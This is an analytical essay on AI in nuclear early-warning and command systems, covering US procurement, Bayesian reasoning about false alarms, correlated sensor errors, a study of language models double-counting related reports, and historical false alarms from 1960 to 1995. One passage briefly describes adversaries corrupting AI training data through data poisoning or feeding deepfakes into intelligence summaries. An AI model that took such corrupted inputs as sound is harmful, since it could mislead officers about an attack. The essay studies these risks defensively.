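DIU describes the software as a tool for space and missile threats in general and does not tie it to nuclear warning. So the request doesn't conflict with the promise the United States made four months earlier to keep a human in the loop when informing the president's decisions. A conflict could arise if the military later connected the automated feeds to the nuclear warning chain.

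Missile defence makes such a connection more likely because it shares some sensors with missile warning. The Alaskan radar, for example, supports both. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that senior American officers see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield. Contractors are preparing for this kind of work by forming partnerships with AI companies. Northrop Grumman announced one with Camgian in July 2026, and BAE has teamed up with Scale AI, according to Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*. AI that the military buys for missile defence could end up shaping nuclear warning without anyone approving it for that purpose.

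The public record supports the following picture of the American projects.

| Project | Step it affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based fusion of warning data | Linking and combining | In service |
| FORGE, new ground processing for warning satellites | Processing satellite data | Second delivery in service since September 2025; no public evidence that it uses machine learning |
| Long-range radar in Alaska | Classification | In service for missile warning; machine learning not established |
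| Northrop Grumman's false-track software | Filtering | Trial complete; use planned for 2025, with no public confirmation |
| STRATCOM's AI tools | Intelligence analysis and planning | In use, according to its commander; details not public |
| DIU's synthesis engine | Most steps | Request to companies |
| AI for Golden Dome | Command and control | Planned |

Space Operations Command, which announced the FORGE delivery, says it makes satellite warning faster, more accurate and harder to hack. Software without AI could produce all three improvements. In November 2026, more than a year after the planned start date, Agahi was still writing about what the false-track software could do "if successful".

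STRATCOM's commanders have mostly described AI as an aid to intelligence and planning. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". A month later he gave the example of a president asking for options, which he would like to provide in a few minutes instead of a couple of hours (quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, 2025). He also ruled out anything like the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*.

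His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, wants to use AI earlier in the warning chain. In August 2026 he said that the military must fuse space sensors with intelligence sources to detect threats better, and that AI can flag signs of change long before an analyst spots them. But he said that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology into use, as GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports. Five months earlier, the command had said that AI was already "integral" to its mission. The two statements are consistent if that AI mainly helps with analysis and planning.

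Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, reach a similar conclusion about the Pentagon as a whole. They judge that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though some work continues, such as on NC3 cybersecurity. If they are right, AI is more likely to influence a nuclear decision today through an intelligence report than through a missile track.

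Much less is public about Russia and China. The Russian missile commander's remark in December 2024 implies that his forces were introducing AI for routine tasks, but it doesn't show that the warning system uses AI. In written testimony to Congress, US Air Force general Gebara (2026) described a Chinese policy shift toward "a launch-on-warning or early-warning counterstrike posture". Such a posture would make fast processing of warning data more valuable, which gives China a motive to use AI for it but isn't evidence that China has done so.

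The lack of information is itself a danger. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that states might assume the worst and believe a rival had connected its early-warning system to automatic launch.

### Scarce data, new inputs and deception

Engineers have plenty of data for training models to detect missiles. Northrop Grumman trains its software on archived satellite tracks, both real and false, and the archive grows every month. But there are no real examples for training a model to assess whether a launch is part of a nuclear attack. Engineers would have to simulate them, and DIU counts the ability to generate synthetic data in a vendor's favour. A simulated attack reflects its designers' beliefs about how an enemy would behave. If engineers train and test a model on attacks from the same simulator, a high score shows only that the model has learned those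 beliefs.

The workshop participants judged AI most risky where the stakes are high, real data are scarce and human oversight is difficult. Yet they placed early warning among the "low-stakes" uses because classic AI already combines the data there. That label may be fair for judging whether an object is a missile, but it seems too generous for judging whether the country is under attack, which meets all three of their conditions for high risk.

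Even missile detection becomes less reliable when the inputs change. Stengel said that when countries modify their weapons or build new ones, his team has to add them to the training data. Until it does, the model is classifying missiles it wasn't trained on. Correll's list of new threats includes hypersonic gliders and weapons that can pass through orbit, whose flight paths differ from those of the ballistic missiles in the archives.

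The sensors are changing too. The Space Force retired the last two satellites of its 1970s-era warning constellation in 2026 and is preparing to field a new one (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Satellites with different orbits and sensitivity will record the same plume differently, and Stengel expects more sensitive ones to produce more false tracks. Engineers can retrain the model once they have enough data from the new satellites. Until then, the model's past accuracy is a poor guide to its present accuracy, and the operator's screen might not show that its accuracy has changed.

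An adversary could also cause errors on purpose. It might jam or trick a sensor during a crisis, tamper with hardware in the supply chain, or corrupt the training data long beforehand (*data poisoning*). The workshop participants thought the risk of data poisoning was still high. A forged video or document can also enter an intelligence summary as if it were an ordinary report. Breaking Defense's *No such thing as a regional conflict anymore, Stratcom chief says* (2026) reports Correll's warning that states are experimenting with deepfakes and AI-assisted campaigns to affect government decisions. The attacker need not be the country that appears to be launching, since a third party could gain from making two rivals believe they were at war.

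Major General Ty Neuman, then a senior planner for the Air Force's nuclear forces, acknowledged in 2025 that if someone corrupts the data, "we have no way of actually determining" whether the output is sound. He concluded that a human must stay in the loop to make sure that the data are "exactly right". But a person looking at the same corrupted data can't tell either. Neuman's safeguard works only if that person can check something the corruption hasn't reached, such as the raw feed from a different sensor.

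### The case for using AI

Supporters of AI point to the volume of data. Cotton argued that AI could process terabytes of data that "would otherwise hit the floor". This is a good answer to critics who compare AI with a careful analyst, because much of the data has no analyst to review it. Tired or overloaded operators also miss things, and what they miss may leave no more trace than what a filter removes.

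Stengel expects the problem to grow as sensors improve and considers machine learning "absolutely critical" for helping the person in the loop. Anita McCorvey, who led the false-track project for the Space Force, sees an obligation to reduce what operators must read and evaluate, so that "all they have to do is make the final decision". Her argument is appealing for the thousands of obviously harmless tracks, but weaker for an ambiguous one, because operators find out that something is wrong by reading and evaluating the evidence.

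Agahi adds that AI could recognise a faulty sensor from unusual patterns in its readings, which would help because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Lockheed Martin reports that an AI tool used in satellite maintenance predicted a component's failure more than a year in advance, when traditional monitoring would have given only months of warning. This is the company's own account of one case, and slow wear in a satellite is easier to detect than a sudden fault during an alert.

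Fault detection may still be the best use of AI in the warning chain, because it gives staff an extra reason to doubt an alarm and can leave the original data in place. But a tool that wrongly blames the sensor could lead staff to dismiss a real attack. Fault detection may also not require AI. In June 1980, a simple program that compared NORAD's outgoing missile counts with the satellite data could have caught the faulty chip. The Federation of American Scientists recommends checking, before any AI goes into NC3, whether simpler technology or a change in procedure would bring similar benefits with less risk.

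Some workshop participants hoped that AI would also offset human bias by presenting a more balanced analysis. Agahi is more cautious, because deciding whether a launch is a threat depends on political and military context that a model may lack. A system could detect missiles very well and still not help with that decision.

The published evidence for the filter is encouraging but limited. The filter missed no events in 100,000 tracks, but the strength of that result depends on how many of the tracks were real, which Sodders doesn't report. If the trial had the same mix as normal operations, only about 83 were real. With no misses in 83 real tracks, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3.5% (at the 95% confidence level), or about two missed missiles a year at five real events a month. The result would be much stronger if the trial contained thousands of real tracks.

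Testing the filter on missile types and satellites excluded from its training data, where it is most likely to fail, would provide stronger support. For fault detection, testers could insert faults into recorded data and count both the faults the tool missed and the healthy sensors it wrongly flagged. To support the claim about overloaded analysts, studies would also need to show that operators with the tool catch more errors than operators without it, and that they use the time saved to check doubtful cases instead of handling a larger volume.

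The Space Force could collect some of this evidence by running the filter on live data without showing the operators its results. For each track the filter would have removed, engineers could then check what the operators decided and what the object turned out to be. The operators would keep using data from the existing software, so a mistake by the filter during the trial would not affect a real warning.

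## How much an alarm should be believed

A warning system that detects 99% of attacks can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. This happens when attacks are much rarer than false alarms, as nuclear attacks are. To judge whether an alarm is real, an officer needs the *base rate*, or *prior*, which is how probable an attack was before the alarm sounded. The officer also needs the alarm's *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the alarm is if an attack is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule combines the two:

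odds of attack after the alarm = odds of attack before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% gives odds of 1, and 90% gives odds of 9.

### One alarm, in peacetime and in a crisis

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of how any real system performs. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given peacetime hour is 1 in 10 million, and a sensor raises an alarm in 99% of attacks and one false alarm a year. A year has about 8,766 hours, so the chance of a false alarm in a given hour is about 1 in 8,766. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 1/8,766, or about 8,700. Multiplying the prior odds by 8,700 gives odds of about 0.00087, so the chance that the alarm is real is under 0.1%.

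That probability is low, even for such a good sensor, because false alarms are far more common than attacks. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 10 million per hour, an attack comes about once in 1,140 years. Over that time the sensor raises about 1,140 false alarms and probably one true one, and the officer can't tell from the alarm itself which kind it is.

In a crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to 1 in 10,000 per hour, which adds up to about 7% over a month. The same alarm from the same sensor then gives odds of 0.87, or a 46% chance of attack. Only the political situation has changed, so any "probability of attack" shown on a screen necessarily depends on someone's assumption about that situation.

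A crisis can also make the sensor's alarms less reliable, because operators may accept weaker evidence to save time. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, the 46% would fall to 8%.

The likelihood ratio also depends on what counts as an alarm. One false alarm a year is about the rate that Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, derived from NORAD's threat assessment conferences. NORAD held 78 display conferences on possible threats in 1979. If every such conference counted as an alarm, the ratio would be only about 110, and an alarm in the crisis would mean a 1% chance of attack.

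Researchers have disagreed over which definition to use. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) concluded in *Accidental Nuclear War* that under launch on warning, a false alarm bad enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. Marsh had already objected that an earlier model by two of these researchers counted every display conference as a false alarm. Anyone who quotes a false-alarm rate should therefore say which step of the warning process it describes.

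AI scores can also contain a hidden prior. Suppose engineers train a model on simulated cases, half of them attacks, and it gives a new event a score of 99%. Even if the score is perfectly calibrated on the simulations, it is correct only if attacks are as common as non-attacks. The evidence is only 99 times as likely in an attack as in a non-attack. With the crisis prior of 1 in 10,000, the chance of a real attack is about 1%, and in peacetime it is about 1 in 100,000. An officer who read the score as that chance would badly overestimate it, even though the model was working as designed.

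### What a second sensor is worth

To see the case for dual phenomenology, suppose a second sensor with the same error rates also raises an alarm within the hour. If its false alarms are independent of the first sensor's, the officer can multiply the odds of attack by 8,700 again, and the chance of attack in peacetime rises from under 0.1% to about 88%.

Now suppose both sensors' data passes through one AI model, and the model's mistakes make the second sensor repeat half of the first one's false alarms. The second sensor is then about twice as likely to agree with the first if the attack is real than if the first alarm was false (0.99 divided by 0.5), so the peacetime chance of attack stays near 0.2%.

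Much less sharing is enough to do most of the damage, as these illustrative figures show.

| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | Chance of attack after both alarms, peacetime | Same, in the crisis | Average wait for a double false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, except by coincidence | 88% | 99.99% | About 8,800 years |
| 0.1% | 44% | 99.9% | About 900 years |
| 1% | 8% | 99% | About 100 years |
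| 10% | 0.9% | 90% | 10 years |
| 50% | 0.2% | 63% | 2 years |

Marsh calculated how often false alarms from radar and infrared sensors would overlap for long enough to allow a launch. She assumed that the two kinds of sensor together produce one false alarm a year and that the false alarms are independent. Her answer was once in about 19,500 years for an attack with land-based missiles. She concluded that if the United States waits for both kinds of sensor to give warning, it "will probably never accidentally launch a retaliatory strike".

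The arithmetic is correct, but the independence assumption is doubtful. At least two of the six alarms used to calculate her rate began in American computer and communications equipment, not in a sensor. If even one false alarm in a hundred were a common-mode failure, the wait would be about a century.

Independence is also hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that the sensors share fewer than 1% of their false alarms, testers would need about 300 false alarms, none of them shared. At one false alarm a year, that would take 300 years. Testers could instead learn from minor false tracks, which are far more numerous, or from deliberately inserted faults, though minor errors may not spread between sensors in the same way as serious ones.

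When sensors share false alarms, disagreement between them loses much less of its value as evidence than agreement does. In the crisis, suppose the first sensor raises an alarm and the second, which should have seen the missiles by then, detects nothing. Even if the sensors share half of their false alarms, the chance of attack falls from 46% to about 2%, because a working sensor would rarely miss a real attack. A system that shows staff when one sensor has detected nothing therefore preserves a strong check on false alarms.

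Silence can be evidence of an attack, too. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) applied Bayes' rule to the weeks before Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts at the time misread. The meaning of silence depends on its likely cause. A radar that detects nothing is reassuring only if it is working and no enemy has jammed it.

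### Counting the same evidence twice

In the example, the crisis raised the odds of attack a thousandfold. Suppose the fusion software already accounts for this and reports 46%. The leader assumes the figure reflects only the sensors and raises the odds a thousandfold again for the crisis. The leader is now over 99% sure of an attack after one alarm. Each step is reasonable, and the mistake arises only because nobody told the leader that the figure already included the crisis.

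Even without AI, a warning system could have led a president to count the same evidence twice. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes an account by Blair in which NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment, so a crisis and one false satellite alarm could have produced "high confidence". A president who thought this meant that two sensors agreed, and then factored in the crisis, would have counted the crisis twice. According to the same paper, NORAD was also prepared during a nuclear crisis to treat an unexplained sensor outage as a positive sign of attack.

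Using intelligence this way isn't a mistake in itself, because the prior has to be based on something. The danger is that the same two words covered very different evidence. In the example, a crisis plus one sensor gives 46%, while two independent sensors in peacetime give 88%.

Robotics engineers have the same problem when they combine sensor readings. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that readings may be related because they share a source of noise, rely on the same map or prior, or already contain one another's measurements. Treating them as independent makes the combined estimate look more precise than it is. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) considers two estimates that each have a variance of 1 (variance measures the expected spread of the error). Combining them halves the variance to 0.5 if they are independent, but the variance should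 stay at 1 if both contain the same error.

Designers who don't know how closely two estimates are related can combine them using *covariance intersection*, which avoids overstating the precision of the result. If the estimates really were independent, the result is less precise than it could have been. The textbook also recommends checking whether a system's actual errors are as small as it predicted, since persistently larger errors suggest an overlooked connection between estimates. As with calibration, warning staff could run this check on missile tracks but not on attack assessments.

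Language models that summarise intelligence can double count related reports. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives the standard formula for how many independent reports a set of related ones is worth. If the errors in *k* reports follow a bell curve with the same spread, and any two of the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the reports are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent reports, and no number of reports with that correlation is worth more than two.

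The same researchers tested whether language models get this right. They gave each model six yes-or-no reports, three from each of two sources, and asked for the probability that the answer was yes. Each report had a 65% chance of being correct. Because the researchers had generated the reports, they could calculate the correct probability exactly.

When the prompt stated exactly how the reports depended on each other, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the right answer in all but three of 5,952 cases. In a later run, the prompt described the dependence only in words, and they came that close in 32% and 44% of cases, respectively. Part of that drop was unavoidable because the models no longer had the numbers needed for an exact answer. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, did worse even with the numbers. When all three reports from a source were effectively copies, it gave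 them the weight of 2.9 independent reports instead of one.

Telling the models to count each source only once helped Haiku when the reports were copies, but Opus and Sol followed the instruction so exactly that their answers got worse whenever the extra reports contained new information. A blanket instruction is therefore a poor substitute for information about where each report came from. Shao and colleagues probably show these models near their best, because the experiment used short, tidy problems and real intelligence reports seldom come with a stated correlation.

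### What a reviewer adds

A human reviewer is one more source of evidence, and the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a reviewer approves 95% of true alarms and 80% of false ones. An approval is then about 1.2 times as likely for a true alarm as for a false one (0.95 divided by 0.80). In the crisis, an approval raises the estimated chance of attack from 46% to 51%, so the leader learns almost nothing from it. If the reviewer approved every alarm, the ratio would be exactly 1 and an approval would not change the estimate at all.

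This reviewer's rejections are more useful than the approvals. The reviewer rejects 5% of true alarms and 20% of false ones, so a rejection divides the odds of an attack by four and lowers its probability to 18%. A procedure that records only approvals would lose this information.

The value of an approval depends on how well the reviewer recognises false alarms. If the reviewer approved only 10% of false alarms but still approved 95% of true ones, an approval would have a likelihood ratio of 9.5 and would raise the probability that the alarm is true from 46% to 89%. Matching that would take independent approvals from about thirteen of the weaker reviewers, and people on one conference call don't judge independently.

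An inspector should ask how often reviewers approve true alarms and how often they approve false ones. The rate for true alarms can be high even when the review adds nothing, since a reviewer who approves every alarm will approve all the true ones. Experiments can measure how often people approve a machine's wrong outputs, but the test cases have to resemble the false alarms that would reach the reviewer in practice, because a reviewer may easily spot crude errors and still approve the convincing ones that get past an AI filter.

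### False alarms and missed attacks

Reducing false alarms makes each remaining alarm more believable. If a filter removed 80% of false alarms without suppressing any real ones, the likelihood ratio would rise fivefold, and the chance that an alarm in the crisis was real would rise from 46% to 81%. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 99.9% would cut missed attacks to a tenth but barely change the ratio. A supplier who advertises only a high detection rate therefore gives buyers little information about how far to believe an alarm.

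The filter usually removes some real detections too. Suppose engineers tighten the threshold until the sensor gives one false alarm in ten years but detects only 90% of attacks. An alarm in the crisis would now mean an 89% chance of attack, but the sensor would miss one attack in ten instead of one in a hundred. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling (1980) described the choice as between mistaking an attacking plane for a seagull and mistaking a seagull for an attacking plane. He wrote that more money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but that for a given budget, tightening the criteria against one generally loosens them against the other. Better AI might be such ingenuity, but to show that it reduces both errors, its developers would have to report both rates at the same threshold, since moving the threshold alone can lower either one.

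How certain a person needs to be depends on what they are about to do. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, an analyst weighs the harm from a false alert against the harm from a missed attack, and allows for how long the response takes to prepare. In its simplest form, the rule is to act when the odds of attack exceed the harm from acting wrongly divided by the harm from failing to act. If failing to prepare the bombers for a real attack would be 1,000 times worse than starting their engines for nothing, crews should start the engines once the chance of attack exceeds about 0.1%. The 46% chance of attack after the alarm is well above that threshold.

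Launching missiles requires more certainty than moving bombers, because a mistaken launch would start a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. Waiting mainly risks losing the missiles in silos, since the submarines can still fire later. Someone who thought the needless war only nine times worse than that loss would still want to be 90% certain of an attack before launching, and many people would set the threshold far higher. The same 46% alarm falls well short of it. A single label such as "valid warning" is therefore risky, because an assessment that was good enough for moving bombers may reach the president as if it were good enough for firing missiles.

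### When nobody knows the prior

The most serious objection is that nobody knows the chance of a nuclear attack in a given hour, because there are no past nuclear missile attacks from which to calculate a rate. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* acknowledges that probabilities estimated from so little evidence may be "fuzzy".

Published models of nuclear war don't supply the missing prior for Bayes' rule, which is the chance of a real attack. Barrett and colleagues combined past false-alarm rates with estimates of how often crises occur and how leaders might respond. Their median estimate was a 0.9% chance per year that the US or Russia would launch in response to a false warning, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold spread. They treated most inputs as uncorrelated, so false alarms in their model are no more common in a crisis than at other times. Even without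 these limits, the model would not supply the prior, because it estimates the chance that someone will wrongly believe an alarm.

Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, replies that even an estimate to the nearest factor of ten might be useful. The example partly supports him. In peacetime, even if the prior were ten times higher than assumed, one alarm would mean less than a 1% chance of attack, and the right response would still be to doubt it. Such a rough estimate is least adequate in the crisis, when a leader would most want to rely on it. A prior ten times lower turns the 46% into 8%, and one ten times higher turns it into 90%.

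Staff can reduce some of the uncertainty by looking at events outside the warning system. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett) separates 14 ways a nuclear war might start, partly by whether a conventional war or a crisis comes first. Staff can usually tell whether either is under way, so they could agree in advance on a range of prior probabilities of an attack for each situation, rather than having to invent one in the minutes after an alarm.

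Anyone who decides whether to act on an alarm assumes some prior probability of attack, so leaving the prior unstated doesn't avoid the problem. Warning staff could instead report the strength of the sensor evidence separately and show how likely a leader must already have thought an attack was for the alarm to be convincing. With the single sensor in the example, a leader would be 99% sure of an attack after one alarm only if they had put the chance of an attack in that hour at about 1 in 90 before it sounded.

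## False alarms from 1960 to 1995 and how people caught them

Officers who faced false alarms looked for other signs that an attack would have produced, rather than working out the odds of one. They rejected the alarm when those signs were missing. Five alarms between 1960 and 1995 are known well enough to compare what the displays showed, what had gone wrong, what other evidence people had and how long they took to decide.

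Alarms this serious were rare. In the eighteen months to June 1980, American warning staff held more than 3,800 routine missile display conferences but only four threat assessment conferences. Hart and Goldwater found that every routine conference began because a sensor had detected something physical or staff had repositioned or reconfigured a sensor. NORAD officials thought that computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had recorded these incidents before June 1980. Such faults caused two of the four threat assessment conferences.

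### The rising moon, October 1960

The American missile warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reached its first working capability on 1 October 1960, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history. Four days later it reported a possible missile attack. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a formerly secret study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives the most sober account. The system mistook echoes from the moon in one of the radar's beams for missiles, but it predicted no impact points. NORAD and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, both treated the alarm as false.

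A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its pulse. Thule's pulses took 2.6 seconds to reach the moon and return, and by then the radar had sent many more, so the late echoes looked like reflections from much nearer objects. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, Brainerd Holmes, the engineer in charge of the radar project, worked this out at home from a description over the telephone. In 1957 the Air Force had required a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but apparently nobody had considered the moon.

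No second type of sensor could confirm or rule out an attack, because the first operational infrared warning satellite was more than a decade away. Thule also didn't yet have its tracking radar, which was meant partly to reduce false alarms. The evidence against an attack came from the same data that had raised the alarm. McManus (1996), a technician who later worked at Thule, writes in the memoir *BMEWS* that the angles and speeds didn't fit a real threat, although the number of echoes overwhelmed the computer.

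Popular accounts are more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, reports that the system gave the attack a certainty of 99.9%, and notes that accounts disagree about whether the staff were calm or close to panic. Time describes bombers poised on the runways. McManus writes that the doors of NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain bunker were locked for several hours, which can't be right, because in 1959 planners didn't expect the bunker to be ready before 1963. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* credits an officer who reasoned that the Soviets wouldn't attack while their leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. Khrushchev was there that week, but the Pentagon study gives only the missing impact points as a reason for doubting the warning. There is no reliable figure for how long the staff took to recognize the false alarm.

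If the 99.9% figure is genuine, it illustrates a problem with confidence scores. Wright points out that the radar had correctly detected something large coming over the horizon where a Soviet attack would appear. The score could have been accurate about the presence of an object but no help in judging whether it was a missile.

Engineers solved the problem with a filter that shifted the receivers' frequency every second and a half to reject echoes from the moon. According to McManus, the filter also left the receivers slightly out of tune, and warning lights in the control rooms routinely turned yellow while it was on. Crews would have had good reason to ignore a yellow light at moonrise.

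### A test attack on the live displays, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. It involved 1,400 missiles, according to a headline from the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The attack was a simulation for testing NORAD's computers, and it had entered the live warning system.

How the false attack data reached NORAD's warning display is still uncertain. Newspapers at the time blamed someone who had loaded the wrong training tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that version. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls it a distortion, because test software had been running on NORAD's computers and was "inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". In March 1980 NORAD's commander,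 General Hartinger, wrote that tests could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but could not get the money.

Unlike the moon echoes, the false data looked like an attack, because people had written it to simulate one. Defense Secretary Brown acknowledged this in his report to President Carter, which appears with a White House cover note in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately identify the display as false. It showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had found nothing, and neither had the satellites. SAC and the Pentagon received critical sensor data directly, and officers there noticed the mismatch within a minute.

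Brown wrote that the threat assessment conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes. In the meantime, ten fighters took off. The plane from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without him on board. Brown reported that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

The best-known story about this alarm may actually be about the alarm of 3 June 1980. In a memoir that the Archive quotes, the former CIA director Robert Gates describes a 3 a.m. call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, told him that about 250 missiles were coming, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive dates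 the call to 9 November, and UPI (2019) also puts that day's alarm at 3 a.m. But Scott Sagan's history of nuclear accidents, *The Limits of Safety*, puts it at 8:50 a.m. The June alarm did start in the middle of the night, and Odom listened to the conference call about it. The figure of 2,200 would also fit the June fault, which turned zeros into twos.

Brown assured Carter that the possibility of another such incident "has been eliminated", because nobody could now connect the test computer without advance warning. Within four months, test data had entered the system as real twice more, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March, software at a new coastal radar matched a simulated target to a real one. On 6 March, a mistaken instruction led an operator in Australia to put a switch in the wrong position. Staff caught both errors immediately. For the second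 test, organisers had briefed everyone involved 72 hours ahead, turned on lights to mark the test and kept an open telephone line between the sites. Staff caught the error because they knew a test was under way, and they would have no such warning of an unplanned fault.

### The failing chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The count quickly jumped to 200. Six minutes after the first report, the display added 2,020 land-based missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles, followed by 220 land-based ones that had supposedly all landed. These figures come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memorandum to Carter.

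NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros in place of the missile counts. A failing chip in the equipment that prepared them randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screen stayed clear because it received its data by another route, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else. When SAC telephoned, NORAD replied that it had no sign of any launch.

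Staff doubted the warning because sensor reports were missing, the numbers were random, and the command posts were seeing very different attacks. Hart and Goldwater found that staff at all the posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Formally ending the alarm took much longer. The threat assessment conference closed 32 minutes after the first false report, and SAC stood its bomber crews down a minute later.

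Those 32 minutes are less reassuring than the quick diagnosis. SAC had ordered crews to start their engines in under two minutes, as its rules required. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling it set off further preparations, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack. A NORAD talking paper, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), records that the Atlantic command also incorrectly reported signs of submarine-launched missiles. Anyone who heard that report without knowing its origin could have taken it for independent confirmation.

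After the first alarm, engineers installed software to catch a repeat. It missed one on 6 June, when NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. SAC's crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. The chip had also produced a six-second false display on 28 May, too brief for anyone to respond to.

NORAD then added a screen showing its outgoing messages and stopped testing its lines with messages in the attack format. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, concluded that the new message checks should prevent a repeat and that a separate test site should keep simulated attacks out of the live system. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) blamed the false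 warnings on the chip and on lax test procedures, and reported that the system still used incompatible computers.

Hart and Goldwater described "an air of confusion" after staff had identified the error. They asked whether the same people could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. The checks in 1980 all helped staff dismiss false reports, but the incident did not test whether those checks would also have identified a true one.

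### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the bunker that received the data, told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

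The designers had the satellites watch the American missile fields at a shallow angle, partly to avoid reflections and partly so that a rising plume would stand out against dark space. But that night the sun, a satellite and some high clouds lined up so that reflected sunlight looked like plumes.

Memoranda from the same week document the American alarms, but Petrov's reasoning is known mainly from interviews he gave in the 1990s and later, after his former commander, General Yury Votintsev, had made the incident public. Petrov said he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the satellite system was new and didn't fully trust it. The ground radars showed nothing, though missiles just launched from America would not yet have been in range. He also spoke of a gut feeling, and in later interviews said he had never been sure and had put the chances that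 the alarm was real at about even. He decided within roughly five minutes, but could be certain only once enough time had passed for the radars to detect any missiles.

However, an officer who gave much weight to the political situation would have been more inclined to believe the satellites. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that senior Soviet political, military and intelligence figures feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike that year. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before the alarm.

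Petrov's superiors praised him at first. Investigators then reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log during the alarm, and he received no reward. He believed honouring him would have meant blaming the people responsible for the satellite system. The army moved him to a less sensitive post, and he retired the next year. Some Western accounts say the army forced him out, which he denied.

How much depended on Petrov is disputed. He could not launch anything, and his superiors would have had to believe his report and act on it. In 2006 the Russian government said that a retaliatory strike would have required confirmation from several systems. Those may have been the rules, but we can't tell from them what frightened leaders would have done in the minutes before the radars could confirm or contradict the satellites.

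### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a large rocket climbing from the Norwegian coast. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. According to the Arms Control Association, the launch looked on Russian screens like the first phase of an American nuclear attack. Russian officers had long worried that the United States might start a war by exploding a single submarine-launched missile at high altitude to blind their radars before the main strike.

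The radar had correctly detected a rocket. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but an administrative failure kept the notice from reaching the radar crews. More tracking data resolved the alarm by showing that the rocket was heading out to sea, away from Russia. According to published accounts, officers reached that conclusion within several minutes of the launch, but Russia has released no records to confirm the timing.

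President Yeltsin said that the launch had prompted him to activate his mobile nuclear command system, the Russian counterpart of the American president's "football". Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, later called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Sceptics reply that the activation story rests on Yeltsin's word. Some Russian commentators suspected that he wanted to look commanding while his army was struggling in Chechnya. Relations with Washington were fairly good, and there was only one rocket.

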